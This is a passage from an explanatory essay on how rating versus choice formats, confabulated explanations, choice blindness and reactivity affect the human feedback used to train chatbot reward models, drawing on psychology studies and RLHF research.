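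Ratings can be nearly useless when the rater lacks this kind of information. Hsee and colleagues asked students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's mark in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the range of marks gave average ratings of 5.1 for a mark of 1,100 and 5.8 for a mark of 1,400. Those who knew that marks ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave 3.0 and 8.3. Someone rating her first machine-drafted condolence similarly has little idea how good or bad such drafts can be. Developers could show her a range of drafts before she rates any, though the drafts they select would help set her standard.

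On its own, the long condolence might earn a good rating, because it is obviously polite and offers support. Its stock phrases may stand out only beside the plainer message. A side-by-side choice can therefore reveal more than a rating, but it can also give weight to a difference that the grieving friend, who will receive only one message, would not notice. Which format is more informative depends partly on whether the developers want to know which differences the woman can detect or how a single reply will strike someone.

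Some reversals between choices and prices may also occur because people see the bets together when choosing but separately when pricing. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants said his view of a long shot had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something". *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments in which people who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones both when choosing and when setting prices.

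### Ratings and choices of chatbot replies

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same problem in feedback on language models. They had people rate chatbot replies from 1 to 7 and choose between pairs of the same replies, with ties allowed. To compare the two formats, they counted the higher-rated reply in each pair as the winner. The results differed for 59.4% of 500 pairs.

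Most of the disagreements involved ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

The study also doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices. People often disagree even when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring rule gives about 63% agreement between the ratings and the choices. This comparison is only rough, because the two calculations may not pool people's answers in the same way. But much of the conflict between formats could be ordinary disagreement between people.

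Bansal and colleagues suspected that people also looked for different things in each format, so they asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, annotators who chose between replies preferred one because it was dense, while annotators who rated it marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which annotators gave denser replies higher ratings but chose between replies based on accuracy. A handful of explanations is too few to show which pattern is more common.

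The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues collected a larger set of ratings and choices from GPT-3.5 and trained one reward model on each. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies written by a small chatbot, and people compared its picks with replies from a stronger model. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. Training on choices therefore looked about twice as effective when tested with choices, but hardly any different when tested with ratings. The models are long out of date, but the same problem could affect any test that uses held-out judgments in only one format.

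Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference. The same annotators rated both replies in each pair and then compared them, and they could see both replies throughout. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, and the study's design helps explain why. Wang and colleagues averaged several people's answers, which removes a lot of noise. Annotators could see both replies as they rated, so each rating was already partly a comparison. They had also just written down their ratings and may have avoided contradicting them when they chose. The correlation shows that ratings and choices can agree closely under these conditions, but not that they would if people gave them a week apart.

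The rating-trained and choice-trained reward models nearly tied on RewardBench. This result is more impressive for ratings than it looks, because the benchmark tests picking the better of two answers, which should favour training on choices. But its pairs have an accepted right answer, such as working code over broken code, and people are more likely to reverse themselves when each option is better in some respect.

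Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that choices inferred from ratings made relatively poor training data for a choice-based reward model. They suggest that people bring different expectations to rating a reply than to ranking it against another. Ratings also can't show which of two equally rated replies a person prefers, so the poor results might come from this missing information rather than from people applying different standards.

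### Changing what people think the question means

Developers could also try to get people to judge the way the training formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned that a vehicle lost a point for each move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of short clips and chose one from each pair.

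Two clips of a vehicle can sensibly be compared by the points earned so far or by the quality of the decisions. If one vehicle takes a detour to collect a coin while the other heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet, the first has more points but the second has made better decisions. Training a reward model on people's choices requires an assumption about which standard they used. If the assumption is that people count points when they are actually judging decisions, the model can learn the wrong reward.

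Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first showed people either the points each vehicle had earned or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. With about 40 people in each group, both displays moved choices towards the standard shown. Developers need to know the true reward to make these displays, so the experiment only shows that people can be influenced. In a more practical experiment, the researchers taught people one of the standards before asking for their choices. With ten people per group, this also had a clear effect for both standards.

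In another game, people trained to count points still did so, but those trained to judge decisions behaved no differently from an untrained group. The researchers suspect that judging decisions was tiring. They also note that untrained people already tended to judge decisions, which left less room for change.

Rewording the question had smaller effects. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but detectably towards counting points. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with some randomness, a question meant to make people consider a path's expected results instead moved their choices towards judging decisions. With nine or ten people per group, these experiments are too small to show which wording is best.

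In most of the experiments, rewards learned from choices that fit the formula led to near-optimal driving more often. Training people to count points didn't have this effect when they stayed in the same game.

Everyone in these experiments knew how many points each event was worth, so different values can't easily explain their different choices. They answered different questions about the same values. The question "Which is better?" on a form doesn't specify whether the woman should pick the better-written message, the one she would send or the one her friend would rather receive.

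### Error in the answer, or a value formed by answering

All these results fit two broad interpretations. The first is that the woman has a definite value for each message, and every format measures it with some error. The second is that the format helps to create the value it is supposed to measure. Developers who accept the first should correct for the error and combine the formats. If the second is right, combining them averages two different answers, and developers have to decide which way of asking suits their purpose.

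Random slips are not enough to explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a person has one true preference for each pair of bets and sometimes misreports it. No version of the model fit their data, and the closest one required slips in the two directions to be equally common. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of the answers, and made the opposite reversal in only 3.1%. With real money, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether they reversed or were consistent, so they weren't simply indifferent.

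But an error can be systematic, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. Starting from the prize and adjusting too little looks like this kind of error. So does undervaluing a CD player's sound quality because there is no figure to compare it with, especially since supplying the range removed the reversal. In these cases, it is reasonable to say that the format hid something people cared about.

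Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked 11 of the men who had played for real money to reconsider their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and two refused to change anything. The other three changed an answer only after the experimenter showed how she could make money from them. She could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for less.

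These changes are weak evidence that the men had found their true values, because the experimenter was pressing them to be consistent. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. He saw that he would lose 149 points each time round and conceded that his answers didn't fit together. Yet he still accepted each answer on its own, and no correction seemed right to him. He felt that 399 points would be too little for the long shot, and he was sure that he would be happier playing the safe bet.

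A more modest version of the second reading accounts for most of the evidence. People may care about the same qualities throughout but decide how to trade them off only when they answer. Mellers and colleagues could explain reversals between choosing and rating apartments by assuming this. An analysis of six snack-food datasets also supports it, since its models fitted only when the weights on the foods' attributes differed between evaluating and choosing. On this view, the format should matter little when one condolence message is better in every respect, but a lot when one is warmer and the other more tactful. Many tacit values probably involve trade-offs like this, since people can often name two things they care about but can't say how much of one they would give up for the other.

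Existing studies can't cleanly separate the possible reasons for the disagreement. Lichtenstein and Slovic always asked for choices first, Wang and colleagues always asked for ratings first, and Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format. A better experiment would show all participants the same range of examples, then randomly assign them to start by either rating or choosing between the same replies. They would repeat each format, to measure ordinary inconsistency, and switch formats a few weeks later. Finally, they would see their own conflicting answers in random order and decide which to keep, without pressure to be consistent.

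If the formats only distort an existing value, their order should make no lasting difference. Once researchers had corrected for each format's known bias, the two groups' scores should match, and people should tend to settle conflicts between their ratings and choices in the same direction whichever format came first. If answering helps to create the value, the first format should have a lasting effect. People would be more likely to keep an answer if they had given it in the first format, and the two groups would judge new replies differently.

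Even this experiment would not detect a bias that both formats share. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and their ratings favoured the second reply by a similar amount. Better chatbots may have written more of the second replies, or people may favour whatever they read last. Comparing the ratings with the choices can't distinguish between these explanations, but showing the same pairs in the opposite order could.

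## How accurately people can say why they judged as they did

Annotators who favour a reply because they read it last may not give that as a reason when asked. In a famous experiment in which people chose between stockings, the position of the stockings seemed to sway their choices, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a shop was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked.

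Psychologists call a sincere explanation *confabulation* when it does not describe what produced the judgment. If annotators often confabulate, a chatbot trained on their written explanations will learn what they believe makes a reply good, which may differ from what makes them prefer it.

### Reasons inferred from what seems plausible

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people can't observe how they reach a judgment. When asked to explain one, they look for a plausible cause, based on what their culture has taught them and what they have noticed before. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there, though to him this feels like looking inward. His explanation may be right, but only because the plausible cause happened to be the real one.

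Another of their experiments is closer to feedback on a chatbot's writing. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had read the shorter version also predicted that the passage would have increased the impact.

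Nisbett and Wilson also report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, designed to produce both accurate and inaccurate explanations. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she spilled coffee at the interview or mentioned a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not read a file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgments.

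Because different women read different versions, the researchers could calculate the actual effect of each detail. A correlation of 0 in the table means no relationship.

| Quality judged | Women's reports and the actual effects | Women's reports and the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

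The women accurately explained their judgments of intelligence, but people who hadn't made such judgments also guessed the reasons accurately. People generally agree that good academic credentials suggest intelligence, but they have no such agreed rule for liking someone. The women's reports of why they liked someone were wrong in much the same way as the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were using the same common-sense theories.

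This evidence has serious weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And a detail the researchers varied may have been only one of several causes, so people who named a different one may have been right.

The psychologists Smith and Miller objected that the theory couldn't be proved false. They also criticised the statistics in several of the studies and concluded from their own analysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data that the women did have access to their reasons. The correlations in the table compare group averages across only five details, so they can't show whether any individual woman knew what had influenced her.

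The stocking experiment has a more specific problem. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks repeat Smith and Miller's argument that position probably wasn't the immediate cause of anyone's choice. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. If the stockings are identical, she will end up with the pair on the far right, even though she was comparing quality, as she says. Newell and Shanks compare the researchers' conclusion to claiming that someone who views four apartments and picks the last, seen on a Thursday, was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse what causes a decision process with the process itself.

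This is a good defence of the shopper's self-knowledge, but it doesn't make her explanation much more useful as feedback. A manufacturer who believed her would look for a difference in quality that didn't exist. Developers who read that annotators chose the second reply because it was "clearer" could make the same mistake. To interpret the explanation correctly, they would also need to know that people tend to choose the last option when the options are about equally good.

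### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices in which people had something to weigh, unlike the stockings, which gave them no good reason to prefer any pair. Of the 1,144 participants in their five studies, 723 made choices and 421 tried to explain someone else's.

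Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on the same nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the film choosers later had to watch the trailer for one film they had picked. The researchers told all choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, the choosers said how much they had cared about each attribute.

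To check these reports, Morris and colleagues estimated the weight each person had actually given each attribute. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 1. Home A is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2, or about 0.72, to her, and home B about 0.58, so she should choose A. The researchers worked backwards from people's choices to the weights that best explained them. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute, because earlier studies had wrongly assumed that everyone considers every attribute.

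People's reports matched their choices well. The table shows the average correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights.

| Type of choice | Choosers | Choosers' own reports | Observers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, with the same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, with new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | – |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Each observer saw all of one chooser's decisions and received a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. The choosers reported their own weights more accurately, even without such a bonus, which is hard to explain if people only infer their reasons from their own behaviour or from common sense. Morris and colleagues admit that the choosers might have used other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and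 observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When these people were excluded, the averages for the two sets of home choices fell only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

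The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The scientists' average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But their average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

These studies are strong evidence that people can know how much they care about something, but the researchers had already named the nine attributes. For the condolence messages, the equivalent would be a form asking the woman how much she cared about brevity, advice and definite offers of help. She could perhaps fill it in accurately and still be unable to come up with the list herself, which is where "sounds human" failed. The studies therefore test whether people know their weights, not whether they can discover a value that nobody has named. Morris and colleagues did ask participants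 to describe their choices in their own words, but didn't analyse the answers. They also suggest that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when no table lists it.

People's accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. None of the measured traits reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. Developers therefore can't rely on annotators' self-assessments to find those who explain their judgments most accurately.

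Studies of experts have found less accurate self-reports. Newell and Shanks describe 13 stockbrokers whose reported weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights estimated from their stock selections. In two other studies, by Reilly and Doherty, estimated weights predicted held-out judgments better than people's stated weights in almost every case. A developer who wanted only to predict people's next choices would have done better to use the estimated weights.

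Some of that gap may come from how researchers asked. People stated their weights once, after a long series of judgments, while the researchers' estimates of those weights drew on every judgment. People may also treat two attributes as interchangeable. A doctor might sometimes consider a patient's body weight and sometimes blood pressure, because the two usually go together, and then rate both as very important. If the researchers invented patients in whom the two are unrelated, each will seem to have had only a moderate influence.

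Experts were also better at recognising their reasons than at producing them. In a study by Harries and colleagues, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of estimated weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

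In another case, researchers used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors how they made judgments. For 12 of them, the stated rules predicted their judgments better than the estimated weights did. A poor answer in a comment box may therefore be due more to the format than to limits in what the person knows.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments like the stocking study compare groups, so they can't identify which individuals are confabulating. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph.

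Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when their later interviews are counted. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some people justified the swapped photograph with features that only that face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and genuine choices, so a reader could not have used these to detect the confabulations. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents the technique as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

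The experiment doesn't establish that people invent all their explanations. The experimenter gave people false information about what they had chosen, and most trusted it. An explanation invented under those conditions can look just like one based on a real memory.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the trick with chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset released by Anthropic. After each of ten choices, they saw one reply on a new page, were told it was the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected.

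Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of these 200 cases (9%). Wu classified all the justifications by which reply they fitted.

| Type of justification | Share of the 200 swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the reply they originally chose | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that were only in the original choice |
| Fits the swapped reply | 21% | Praises a "clear list of steps" that was only in the swapped reply |
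| Too vague to match either reply | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose a reply connecting the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The explanations were better than the figure of 91% undetected swaps suggests. Only 21% clearly defended the wrong reply. Of the 111 undetected cases in which Wu could match the explanation to a reply, 62% fitted the original choice. Those people were describing the right text, though they may not have given their real reasons for choosing it. The vague explanations would have been nearly useless to a learner even without a swap.

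Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Eleven people pointed out at least one swap during the task, and another nine described the swapping only when a questionnaire asked about it afterwards. Paid workers may assume that the website has made a mistake and answer the question anyway. Others may have thought they were being asked what was good about the reply on the screen. Language models did most of the classification, although Wu says the categories were checked by hand. Many annotation websites also keep both replies visible, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

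Wu then tested the effect of wrong choices, using about 160,000 pairs from the same dataset. Wu reversed the recorded winner in up to half of the pairs, chosen at random, and trained reward models on them. With 30% reversed, the smaller of two models predicted held-out choices only 4.5 percentage points less accurately. But the average gap between the scores it gave preferred and rejected replies had already halved with about 16% reversed. For the larger model, the gap halved with 33% reversed.

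The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why accuracy changes so little. Suppose people choose one reply over another 90% of the time. If 30% of the records are reversed at random, that reply will appear to win 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores falls from about 2.2 to 0.7, but the same reply still scores higher, so a test that counts only correct winners will not detect most of the error.

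The damage was greater when Wu reversed the closest pairs, where people are most likely to be unsure. When half the records were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 replies worked no better than picking at random, according to scores from a model trained on the original records.

In the first experiment, Wu swapped the replies only after people had chosen, so the original choices were unaffected. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many recorded choices are wrong, and the 91% can't be used as the proportion of reversed records in the second experiment. If the woman picked the plain condolence and then defended the long one when a website showed it as her choice, her explanation would be unreliable, but her original choice could still have expressed what she values.

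Showing people the same pairs again without a swap, as Keswani and colleagues did with pairs of kidney patients, would test their choices better. Wu's participants agreed with the winners recorded in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of these choices were close or that people wanted different things. Either would be a problem even if everyone could explain their choices perfectly.

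### Moral principles people follow but do not state

In moral judgment, people's choices sometimes follow a pattern that their explanations leave out. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people mention three principles that seem to guide their judgments. According to these principles, harm is worse if someone

- causes it by acting rather than by failing to act
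- intends it as a means to a goal rather than foreseeing it as a side effect
- touches the victim.

Cushman and colleagues found that when people justified their judgments, they generally mentioned whether harm was caused by action or omission and whether it involved physical contact, but not whether it was intended or only foreseen. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone may think it worse to push a man into its path, so that his body stops it, than to divert it onto a track where it will kill a man. If asked why, she might mention the push, but she is less likely to say that the man's death is a means of saving the five in the first case and only a foreseen side effect in the second.

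In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied a large online sample and found that people's moral judgments followed the *principle of double effect*, which treats harm caused as a side effect more leniently than harm used as a means. Most people's justifications couldn't account for this pattern. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some such patterns are present in early childhood.

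This is close to the definition of a tacit value, and a reward model might pick it up from enough of these judgments. But people may not be using the philosophers' principle when they judge. Newell and Shanks warn that when people's behaviour fits a rule they can't state, they may be following a simpler rule or comparing each case with others they remember. Either could lead to different judgments from the principle in new cases, so the reward model might still learn the wrong thing.

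People may not endorse a principle even when they can state it. Someone may realise that physical contact affected her judgment and decide that it shouldn't have. Her explanation would then be useful because it would reveal an influence she wants the chatbot to ignore.

Sometimes people hold on to a moral judgment even when they can't defend it. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*. Their best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people said this was wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, some dropped their reasons but still judged the act wrong. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite such findings as a central motivation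 for the view that moral judgments come from fast, automatic intuitions instead of conscious reasoning.

Edward Royzman and colleagues later challenged this interpretation. They found that many people didn't believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed. Some also thought incest was wrong whether or not it caused harm, which is a reason even if the interviewer doesn't accept it. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, they found little evidence of people who had no reasons for their judgment.

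The disagreement matters for anyone who questions annotators about their feedback. If the woman calls the long condolence insincere, a developer could reply that a chatbot can't be sincere about anything. She might drop the word and still dislike the message. The reply wouldn't show that her objection was empty, because she may have meant that the message sounds like something nobody would say to a friend.

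### Which reasons people report well

Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will report an influence accurately when they notice it, when it seems a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible causes. They expect accuracy to be highest where a culture or profession has clear rules. Mechanics, for example, should be able to say how they decide whether a car has ignition trouble, because someone taught them what to look for. An annotator checking whether a chatbot got its facts right also has fairly clear rules to follow, while one judging whether a condolence sounds sincere has far fewer.

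They also list influences that people are likely to miss. Applied to the condolence messages, their suggestions give the following predictions.

| Possible influence on the woman's choice | Would she mention it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The long message calls grief a journey | Probably | The phrase is easy to notice and a plausible thing to dislike |
| The plain message contains no advice | Less likely | People tend to overlook things that are absent |
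| The drafts she read earlier were worse | Less likely | A question about a message draws attention to the message, not its context |
| She read the plain message last | Very unlikely | It seems an absurd reason to prefer a message |

Nisbett and Wilson offered this list partly as speculation, and Morris and colleagues have since shown that people know more about their choices than the theory implies. But the newer studies didn't test whether people notice absences or the effects of order. The second row is the most worrying for written feedback, because leaving something out may be a large part of what makes a message tactful. A direct question could help. The woman might not think of advice on her own, but if asked about it, she might recognise immediately that she was glad to be spared it, much as the doctors could recognise their own charts.

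Delay probably makes explanations less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to forget the details of what they judged and fall back on stereotyped reasons, so a questionnaire at the end of the day should produce more mentions of "clarity" and "helpfulness" than a question asked right after each choice. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Lagnado and colleagues in which people rated how much they relied on each piece of information after every prediction, and these ratings closely matched how they had used the information. Asking so often could change how people judge, although it didn't affect their overall accuracy in that study.

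Even a prompt, plausible explanation may contain little information about the person who gave it. If an annotator says she preferred a reply because it was accurate and easy to follow, almost anyone could have guessed that. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a control that developers could use. Someone else guesses her reasons, and the developers measure how much better her own explanation predicts her judgments than the guess does. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's own reports explained more of the variation in their weights than observers' reports did, about twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. Nobody has established that free-written comments on chatbot replies have a similar advantage.

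## How explaining a judgment can change it

*Reactivity* occurs when asking people to report or explain a judgment changes it. If a feedback form asks for reasons before the judgment, those reasons may influence it. If the judgment is already recorded, an inaccurate explanation can't alter it.

Timothy Wilson, who reported the stocking experiment with Richard Nisbett, later studied how explaining a judgment can change it. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who likes a Monet painting. She finds it hard to explain why, but can easily say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. She may then lower her opinion of the painting to match these reasons, at least for a while. The reasons came to mind because they were plausible and easy to put into words, and they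 may have had little to do with her first reaction.

The same process could reverse the woman's choice between the two condolence messages. Suppose, as an invented example, that she judges messages by two qualities, each on a 7-point scale.

| | Plain message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like a friend talking (hard to explain) | 7 | 3 |
| Spells out sympathy and support (easy to explain) | 3 | 7 |
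| Overall, if sounding like a friend counts for 75% | 6 | 4 |
| Overall, if sounding like a friend counts for 40% | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Her opinion of each quality stays the same, but writing down her reasons makes her give more weight to the quality she can describe, and that is enough to make her prefer the long message.

### Strawberry jam and college courses

The best-known evidence comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In its first study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each one. Before giving their ratings, about half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. According to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiment demonstrations, the jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in a magazine test with seven trained tasters.

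The students' ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings when the students hadn't explained their tastes, but at only 0.11 when they had.

The second study compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion, in this case student evaluations of the courses. Wilson and Schooler asked some students to analyse why they felt as they did about the courses, and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did.

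Wilson and Schooler suggest a different reason for each result. Analysing reasons can make people focus on the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes can make their judgments more moderate, so they distinguish less between the options. A feedback form that asks for separate scores for accuracy, tone, clarity and length before an overall score could have the second effect, because most replies are good in some ways and bad in others. If the form reduced the woman's chance of picking the plain message from 88% to 73%, the gap between the two messages' scores in a Bradley-Terry model would halve, although she cared as much as before.

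The jam study has several weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, points out that the students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most also had to taste all five jams before explaining their opinion of any, so they may have forgotten the subtler differences and relied on obvious ones such as chunkiness. In an early version of the study, students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of these students.

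The jam study seems to have no published direct replication, successful or failed. Its result therefore rests on 49 students, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. Wilson and Schooler concluded cautiously that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

A more basic objection is that students don't have to like the jams that experts like. Wilson and his colleagues concede this in the 1993 paper, writing that nobody has grounds for criticising people who are happy with their choices. To answer the objection, they needed to find out whether people who gave reasons before choosing would be happy with their choices later.

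### Posters that people regretted choosing

Wilson and colleagues showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including two captioned photographs of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The researchers had told the first group that nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter threw the sheets in the bin. The students then rated each poster from 1 to 9.

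| Average rating | Monet | Van Gogh | Balloon cartoon | Cat on a rope | Cat at a fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who gave no reasons | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Students who gave reasons | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The experimenter then told each student that she could take a poster home, and left the room while the student chose. Of the students who hadn't given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

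The written reasons help explain the difference. For each humorous poster, students listed about twice as many reasons for liking it as for disliking it. For each painting, the two numbers were much closer, even though the other group strongly preferred the paintings. It was apparently easier to say what was good about a poster of a cat on a rope than about a Monet. The opinions implied by each student's reasons correlated with her ratings at 0.93 on average.

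About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned the students. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied overall, although both groups had initially given the posters they took home similarly high ratings.

Wilson and colleagues think that the students forgot their reasons and went back to their usual way of judging pictures. The study supports this only indirectly. People may tire of jokes faster than of paintings, and only one student in the control group chose a humorous poster, so there is almost no comparison for the students who chose one after giving reasons. Students who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also somewhat less satisfied than control students who chose one. The theory doesn't clearly predict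 this, unless some of them had switched from one painting to the other.

Even so, the poster study is better evidence than the jam study that giving reasons can make a choice worse, because its standard is the students' own later opinions. It also suggests that when people give feedback on AI systems, a judgment they make just after explaining their reasons may be a poor guide to what they will want in a month. Hixon and Swann (1993) cite several other experiments in which thinking weakened the link between people's attitudes and their behaviour.

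### Describing a face

Describing something in words can also make it harder to recognise. This effect, called *verbal overshadowing*, became famous through experiments that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then wrote a description of the robber's face. Those who had described him were less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up.

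Later studies found smaller effects, and Schooler (2014) himself says the finding is sometimes hard to replicate and sometimes disputed. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, all of which published their plans before collecting data. Participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. Later they tried to identify him among eight photographs.

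The organisers had accidentally swapped two of the tasks, so people described the robber immediately after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. When a laboratory noticed, 22 of the teams reran the experiment with the crossword first, which let the researchers measure how much the timing mattered.

| Order after the video | Drop in correct identifications, original study | Drop in the replication |
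|---|---|---|
| Description, delay, line-up | 22 percentage points | 4 points (31 laboratories) |
| Delay, description, line-up | 25 percentage points | 16 points (22 laboratories) |

All 22 laboratories found a drop when people wrote the description just before the line-up. When they wrote it earlier, the effect was so small that no single laboratory could distinguish it from zero, although it was detectable in the combined results. The design doesn't show whether the delay before the description or the delay after it made the difference.

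It isn't clear that describing the robber damaged people's memory of his face. Among people who got the line-up wrong, those who had described him were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick an innocent man. Describing him may just have made them more reluctant to pick anyone. Every line-up contained the robber, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

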